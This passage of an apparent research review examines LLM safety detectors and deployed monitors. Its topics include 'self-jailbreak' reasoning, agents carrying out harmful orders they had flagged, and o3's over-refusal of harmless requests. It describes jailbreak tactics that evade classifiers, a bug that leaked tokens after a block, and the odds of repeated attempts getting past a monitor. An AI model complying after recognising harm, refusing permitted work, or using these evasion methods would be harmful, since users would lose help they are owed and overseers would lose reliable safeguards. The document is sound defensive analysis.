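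Only five of the 45 categories received the same type of rule for all four models. An operator who relies on a model's unstated norms would therefore have trouble predicting that model's behaviour from another model's, or even from the model's own description of its behaviour.

### Reasoning that leads to compliance

Researchers can look through a reasoning model's written steps for the point at which a recognised risk stops affecting the answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* divides these steps into three stages: identifying a risk, analysing it and choosing a response. It calls a case a "self-jailbreak" when the model identifies the harm at the first stage but its later reasoning leads to an unsafe answer.

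Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe responses analysed, and for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. In the rest, the model had not recognised the harm. The researchers sorted the self-jailbreaks into three types, with these shares for DeepSeek-R1:

| Type | What happens in the reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The model decides that a disclaimer is enough and answers | 57.0% |
| Benign reframing | The model supposes an innocent purpose, such as study | 40.9% |
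| Logical fallacy | The model gets lost in the prompt's contradictory conditions | 2.1% |

These percentages cover only unsafe responses, so they do not mean that DeepSeek-R1 answers 93.7% of the requests it recognises as harmful. If a model mentions risk in almost all of its reasoning, it will have done so before most of its unsafe answers, even if it usually refuses.

A detector has to consider innocent purposes to avoid flagging harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so benign reframing isn't always a mistake. It becomes a problem when the model invents a purpose that nothing in the request supports.

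The researchers also trained Qwen3 models on reasoning that kept the original recognition of harm but replaced the steps after it. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of harmful responses on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 3.2%, with little change in its average score on mathematics, science and coding tests. This supports the view that the failure happens after the model recognises harm. The evidence is not conclusive, because training on 15,000 harmful requests could also have taught the model to refuse more often in general.

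Ri and colleagues could often predict a model's decision before the model had written any reasoning, so the written steps may not produce the decision. A model that writes "the user could be a student" may be justifying an answer it was already likely to give.

### Why judgement and conduct come apart

One explanation is that a direct request brings the model's training to assist into conflict with its training to avoid harm, while a classification question does not. Answering "harmful" or "harmless" neither gives the user dangerous information nor denies them help. The warn-but-answer pattern fits this explanation, but none of these studies separates the effect of this conflict from the effects of other differences between the two prompts.

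A simpler explanation is that a model often makes no judgement until someone asks for one. In *SEAM*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with thinking off almost never mentioned the relevant personal fact before confirming a harmful booking. With thinking on, it stated the conflict in at least 63% to 69% of its harmful runs, so a missing judgement can't explain most of those runs.

Some of those judgements may have been lost between steps. One DeepSeek agent noted that a skin ointment containing paraffin was dangerous for a client who smoked in bed, and that it should not place the order. Three steps later, it placed the order. The test setup did not return the agent's earlier reasoning to it at later steps, so the agent may have lost the conclusion without deciding to ignore it.

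A third explanation is that judging harm and refusing depend on different internal signals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes at each token, at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At each position, they compared a new hidden state $h$ with the average for harmful instructions the model had refused and the average for harmless ones it had accepted:

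$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means the state is closer to the first group. At the end of the instruction, most harmful requests that the model went on to accept were still in the harmful group, and most harmless requests that it went on to refuse were in the harmless group. At the end of the formatting tokens, the states instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. These results match both kinds of incoherence.

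Grouping alone doesn't show that a model uses these signals, so Zhao and colleagues also changed them. They calculated a "harmfulness direction" from the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless instructions, and a separate "refusal direction" at the later position. Adding either direction to the state of a harmless request could make the model refuse, but this would also happen if both directions represented the same thing.

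To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers added a question about harm to a harmless request such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" A direction that represents harm should produce a yes, while one that only triggers refusal should produce "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made the models tend to answer "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction still produced "No". This is good evidence that the two directions are distinct.

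Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving most of the harmfulness signal intact. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. The researchers used this signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 across several kinds of jailbreak. Latent Guard needs labelled examples, so it is not a zero-shot detector, and it needs access to the model's internal states, so someone who only uses a provider's API can't use it.

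Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, also found a harm signal, using larger collections of prompts. They trained a small classifier on hidden states from four model families, and the signal for harmful prompts grew stronger from layer to layer. Because they read the signal without changing it, their results show that the information is present but not that the model acts on it. Neither study tested a large reasoning model such as o3, in which the two signals could be linked differently.

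### Whether a separate check adds protection

If models often recognise harm and then fail to act on it, a second call to the same model could catch some of the failures. The chance that harm still gets through is

$$P(\text{harm gets through}) = P(\text{harmful act}) \times P(\text{check misses it} \mid \text{harmful act})$$

The second factor matters more, because a check that misses few harmful requests overall is of little use if the ones it misses are those the model goes on to carry out.

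The paired verdicts from *SEAM* give an estimate. Suppose that an operator had blocked every task that the separate question flagged. With thinking on, the shares of harmful tasks carried out would have changed as follows:

| Model | Carried out without a check | Carried out with the check | Check misses, all harmful tasks | Check misses, tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 11.9% |
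| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17.5% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 11.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 44.9% | 8.4% | 10.0% | 18.8% |

The check would have prevented more than four fifths of the harmful actions, but it would also have stopped 9% to 15% of the harmless tasks and required an extra model call. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers selected the relevant pages and presented them together. A check on a live agent would first have to find those pages among everything the agent had opened.

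In a less favourable test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was interrupted on the final review page and asked whether to carry out the action. The model kept its recent screenshots and the text history of the task. Harmful confirmations fell only from 91.8% to 86.4% without thinking, and from 75.9% to 64.4% with it. The question reduced the rate more when the personal fact was on the review page itself, from 64% to 37% with thinking. The rate hardly changed when the fact was in an email the model had read several screens earlier.

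The same model can therefore provide substantial protection when it is given all the evidence in a fresh call, but much less when asked in the middle of a task. A general reminder to check current and earlier screens before each action had an intermediate effect. It cut harmful actions by about 22 points, but with thinking on, the agent still carried out 28.3% of the harmful tasks.

Critics of self-checking object that a judge and an answerer with the same weights share blind spots. The table above partly supports them. The check's miss rate was about twice as high on the tasks that the agent carried out as on all harmful tasks, and about four times as high for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. But some tasks may be difficult for every model. To measure the effect of shared weights, researchers would need to have a different model of similar ability check the same tasks, then compare its misses with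 the agent's actions.

Whether a separate check helps also depends on the kind of attack. If a jailbreak only weakens the refusal signal, the check should still have a good chance of recognising the harm. A disguise that hides the request's meaning could get past both calls, provided the model can still carry out the request without recognising its purpose. Using a different model as the judge may reduce this risk, but both models may still make the same errors, and the three-model vote in BELLS brought only a small gain.

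## What deployed systems show about cost, speed and reliability

A detector can do well on a test set but be too slow or expensive to check every message on a large service. It also has to keep working when users retry after a block or a provider replaces the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some details of the detectors they run on their own products, and BELLS-O measures the price and speed of detectors that other companies can use.

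### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to assess with Safety Reasoner, the model it uses internally to apply its policies. It does this because models of this kind can need so much time and computation that they are hard to run across a whole platform, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

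The first classifier in a system can screen for a topic rather than for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) notes that one of OpenAI's systems begins with a model that only determines whether content is related to biology. A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, but a request that disguises its topic may never reach the more capable model.

In some circumstances OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for its verdict. The company says it can still intervene if the model detects unsafe content, but a response could reach the user before the verdict is ready. This is tolerable when an operator can limit the harm afterwards, for example by removing a post, but riskier for weapon-making instructions, which a user can copy in seconds.

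*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that OpenAI also added misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference in the external deployment of its model Astra, and that this takes significant compute. The account is second-hand, and monitoring an agent's own conduct is a different task from screening users' requests. But it suggests that OpenAI will use the compute needed to check all traffic of one type when it considers the risk high enough.

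### The biological-risk monitor released with o3

With o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI introduced a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" that checks for biological and chemical risks and can block a model's responses. Red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours testing for biological risks and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. When OpenAI simulated the monitor's blocking on these conversations, the monitor missed four, a detection rate of 98.7%.

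This figure measures a dedicated safety monitor, not o3 as a zero-shot detector. The monitor is similar to one that OpenAI used for GPT-4o's image generation, and the company doesn't say which model it runs on or how it was trained. OpenAI also reports no result for a version without reasoning, so the test can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

With 309 conversations, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 96.7% to 99.5%. The lack of a false-positive rate is a bigger limitation, because a monitor that blocked every conversation about biology would have scored 100% on this test.

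OpenAI cautions that the simulation leaves out users who try a new strategy after a block, and says it relies on additional human monitoring for them. A simple calculation shows why they matter. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.987^{50} \approx 48\%$$

Real attempts to get past the monitor are not independent. The monitor will probably block many variants of a request for the same reason, but a persistent user can learn from each block. An operator can reduce this risk by suspending accounts after repeated blocks.

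The same system card has a result that comes closer to testing o3's own recognition of harmful requests. When o3 has access to OpenAI's image generator, it can refuse to use it if it detects a prompt that may break the company's policies. OpenAI tested the whole safety system with different models in this role, using adversarial prompts selected by people:

| Model that decides whether to call the image generator | Harmful requests without an unsafe result | Harmless requests fulfilled |
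|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 86% |
| o3 | 98% | 55% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 64% |

OpenAI describes the models as performing "at parity", which fits the first column but not the second. With o3, the system refused 45% of the harmless requests, compared with 14% with GPT-4o. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer wrong refusals. The test also combines o3's decisions with those of other filters, and a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that o3 classified the request as harmful. Still, the results give no sign that o3 is better than GPT-4o at telling harmful image requests from harmless ones.

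### Speed and price in BELLS-O

Waibl and colleagues measured how long each detector took and what it cost. The table covers the five detectors in the top group for output classification:

| Detector | Type | Seconds per output | Price per 1,000 outputs | Price in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | trained guard model | 0.13 | $0.086 | $0.011 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | trained guard model | 0.37 | $0.243 | $0.003 |
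| Ministral 3B | general-purpose | 0.44 | $0.014 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | general-purpose | 0.76 | $0.107 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | general-purpose | 1.12 | $0.950 | – |

GPT-5.2 took almost nine times as long as Qwen3Guard and cost eleven times as much, with no significant difference in detection rate. GPT-5.2 was running at its lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning would make it slower and more expensive.

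Guard models are usually faster than general-purpose models. Their median time on content moderation was about a fifth as long, and Ministral 3B was the only general-purpose model that took less than half a second. Part of the gap comes from the test setup. The researchers ran many guard models on their own rented hardware, so those times exclude network delay, but called the hosted models over the internet from one location in the United States. Among hosted detectors alone, guard models were still about three times as fast.

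Price depends more on how an operator runs the model. When Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard process one text at a time, their prices both work out at about $2.40 per hour of computing time, so the operator pays for a processor that is partly idle. Processing texts in batches cut PolyGuard's price by a factor of about 80. Without batches, it cost more than twice as much as gpt-oss-120b and 17 times as much as Ministral 3B. A company with little traffic might therefore pay less for a small hosted general-purpose model than for its own guard model, although Ministral's high false-positive rate on outputs could cancel the saving.

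The case for using general-purpose models is stronger on disguised requests, where they raise fewer false alarms than dedicated detectors. On the jailbreak and prompt-injection sets, GPT-5.2 took an average of 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost $1.05 per 1,000 prompts. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b took 2.46 seconds and cost $0.14, and its detection rate on jailbreaks was about two points lower. An operator that can accept the longer delay could save most of the money it would spend on GPT-5.2 by using gpt-oss-120b instead.

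### A two-stage example

An operator can combine a cheap detector with an expensive one. Suppose that a service has to check one million outputs. Qwen3Guard reads all of them in batches and sends those it finds suspicious to GPT-5.2, which makes the final decision. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the prices per output and $r$ is the share that goes on to the second stage, checking $N$ outputs costs

$$C = N\,(c_1 + r\,c_2)$$

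Assume that Qwen3Guard sends on 2%, or 20,000 outputs. To compare detection, assume also that 1,000 of the million outputs are harmful and that both models keep their detection rates from BELLS-O:

| | GPT-5.2 on everything | Qwen3Guard, then GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of Qwen3Guard | – | $11 |
| Cost of GPT-5.2 | $950 | $19 |
| Total cost | $950 | $30 |
| Harmful outputs caught | 954 | 912 to 954 |

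The two-stage system costs about 3% as much, but it probably catches fewer harmful outputs. Qwen3Guard misses 42 of the 1,000, and these never reach GPT-5.2, so the system can catch at most 958. GPT-5.2 will also clear some of the harmful outputs that Qwen3Guard flags. The system catches 912 if the two models miss entirely different outputs, and about 914 if their errors are independent.

Qwen3Guard alone would catch 958 harmful outputs for $11. The extra $19 for GPT-5.2 therefore buys fewer false alarms, since GPT-5.2 can clear most of the roughly 19,000 harmless outputs that reach it. The $19 could also pay for a check against the operator's own policy, which Qwen3Guard's fixed categories may not match.

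To catch more harm, the operator has to make the first stage send on more outputs. Sending on 10% instead of 2% would raise the total cost to $106. This helps only if the additional outputs include harmful ones that Qwen3Guard had missed, and it can't catch harmful outputs that the first stage rates as entirely safe.

The $11 estimate is also for batched processing, while BELLS-O measured the 0.13 seconds with one item at a time. An operator who needs an immediate verdict on each output may pay closer to $86 for the first stage. The total would then be $105, still about a ninth of the cost of running GPT-5.2 on everything.

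*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that took little compute rejected most of the negative examples. Some systems send on only the cases the first detector is uncertain about. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a wider margin of uncertainty sent more items to the next stage, which raised costs and reduced misses. F1 barely changed on four of the five datasets for which the paper compares two margins. This design depends on the first detector being uncertain when it is wrong, so it would not suit a reasoning detector whose scores are close to 0 or 1.

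### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic uses general-purpose models before deployment to write training data for smaller classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers that cover the list. Other steps translate and paraphrase these texts or wrap them in jailbreaks. One classifier trained on the results checks the user's input, and another checks the output token by token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

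The researchers also tested a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a detector, prompting it in three ways: zero-shot, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 examples. They compared it with trained classifiers based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, on disguised requests about chemical weapons. The trained classifiers blocked the most jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals on ordinary traffic and used the least computation.

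This is strong evidence for training a classifier when an operator has one well-defined danger to guard against. It is consistent with BELLS-O, where general-purpose models did better than dedicated detectors on jailbreaks across many subjects, because Anthropic's classifiers had learned one subject in detail, including many disguises for it. The comparison also favoured the classifiers in some ways, because the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using their own jailbreak data. The prompted model used more computation partly because it was larger.

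With the trained classifiers, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

The study's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on all ten of its forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 estimated hours. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. The participants did not attack the later version, which was practical to deploy.

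### Reducing the cost of Anthropic's classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a harmless text, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model replace revealing words in its answer with innocent ones, so that the output classifier would not flag it. The researchers therefore trained an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the request.

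This cost 50% more than the original design, so they added a cheaper first stage. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the internal states Claude computes anyway while it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The table shows how the designs compare:

| Design | Computation compared with the original | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
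|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counts as serious if one attack obtains substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The counts of serious vulnerabilities are too small to rank the designs reliably. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, which is not far above the one found. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

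The savings are much better established. In the third design, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and sends on about 10% of traffic. For every unit that the second classifier would cost on all traffic, the system pays

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounts for about 77% of the cost, so making the second stage cheaper would save little. Using a probe as the first stage removes most of that stage's cost because the probe reuses computation Claude has already done. In a month-long shadow deployment, which ran on live traffic without affecting users, the probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to the second stage.

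Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first study, but the improvement appears smaller in their table. The original design refused 0.073% in their tests, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any harmful exchanges that the system correctly stopped, so it is not a false-positive rate.

A company that uses Claude only through an API can't build such a probe. It could build one with an open-weight model, or follow the earlier part of Anthropic's method and use a general-purpose model to write training data for a small guard model.

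### Failures in a running service

A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model. The web version of the o3 and o4-mini system card now has a notice that the system is no longer in production. OpenAI also cautions there that scores for live models may differ slightly from those at launch. A company that had adjusted its policy text and threshold to o3 would have to test them again on a successor. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model, which changes only when the company replaces it. Otherwise, it can at least keep a fixed set of labelled examples and test the model on them after every change.

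Hosted detectors may also return no verdict. In Waibl and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a readable verdict on only 1,336 of the 2,228 prompt-injection prompts, so its published scores leave out 40% of them. Providers may also block text before the model can classify it, which BELLS-O counts as a harmful verdict. Google's filter blocked about 33 of the 100 output pairs on harm to minors before they reached Gemini 2.5 Flash. A block may be a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't show which rule the text broke. A child-protection team that needs to sort such material by severity could find the detector unusable for that task.

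The text being classified can be written to sway the detector, for example by including instructions addressed to it. Training a model to follow policies doesn't necessarily make it more resistant. In OpenAI's tests of whether a user's message could override the system's instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which is trained to follow policies, resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for plain gpt-oss-120b. The rates for the smaller versions were 51.2% and 63.9%, respectively. These tests used ordinary chats, so the rates may differ when the models classify content, but operators should include such attempts in their own tests.

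A correct verdict does not help if the surrounding software fails to act on it, and testing the classifier alone will not reveal such a failure. During Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

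### Limits on outside verification

Most of the evidence about these systems comes from the companies that run them. Waibl and colleagues left the constitutional classifiers out of BELLS-O because other companies can't use them separately from Claude. Outsiders can't run Safety Reasoner or the o3 monitor on their own test sets either. They can test gpt-oss-safeguard, which does a similar job, but it scored lower than Safety Reasoner on OpenAI's policies.

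Some outside organisations get access by invitation. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute an early version of the safeguards for o3 and o4-mini. The same institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI attacked various versions of Anthropic's newer system. Such tests can find weaknesses the company missed, but an early or intermediate version may behave differently from the one people use.

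The companies have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, since a full description of a system could help attackers. Sharma and colleagues withheld certain details for that reason. It applies less to error rates. OpenAI could publish the false-positive rate of the o3 monitor without explaining how to get past it, and an independent tester could measure both kinds of error on private examples without publishing them.
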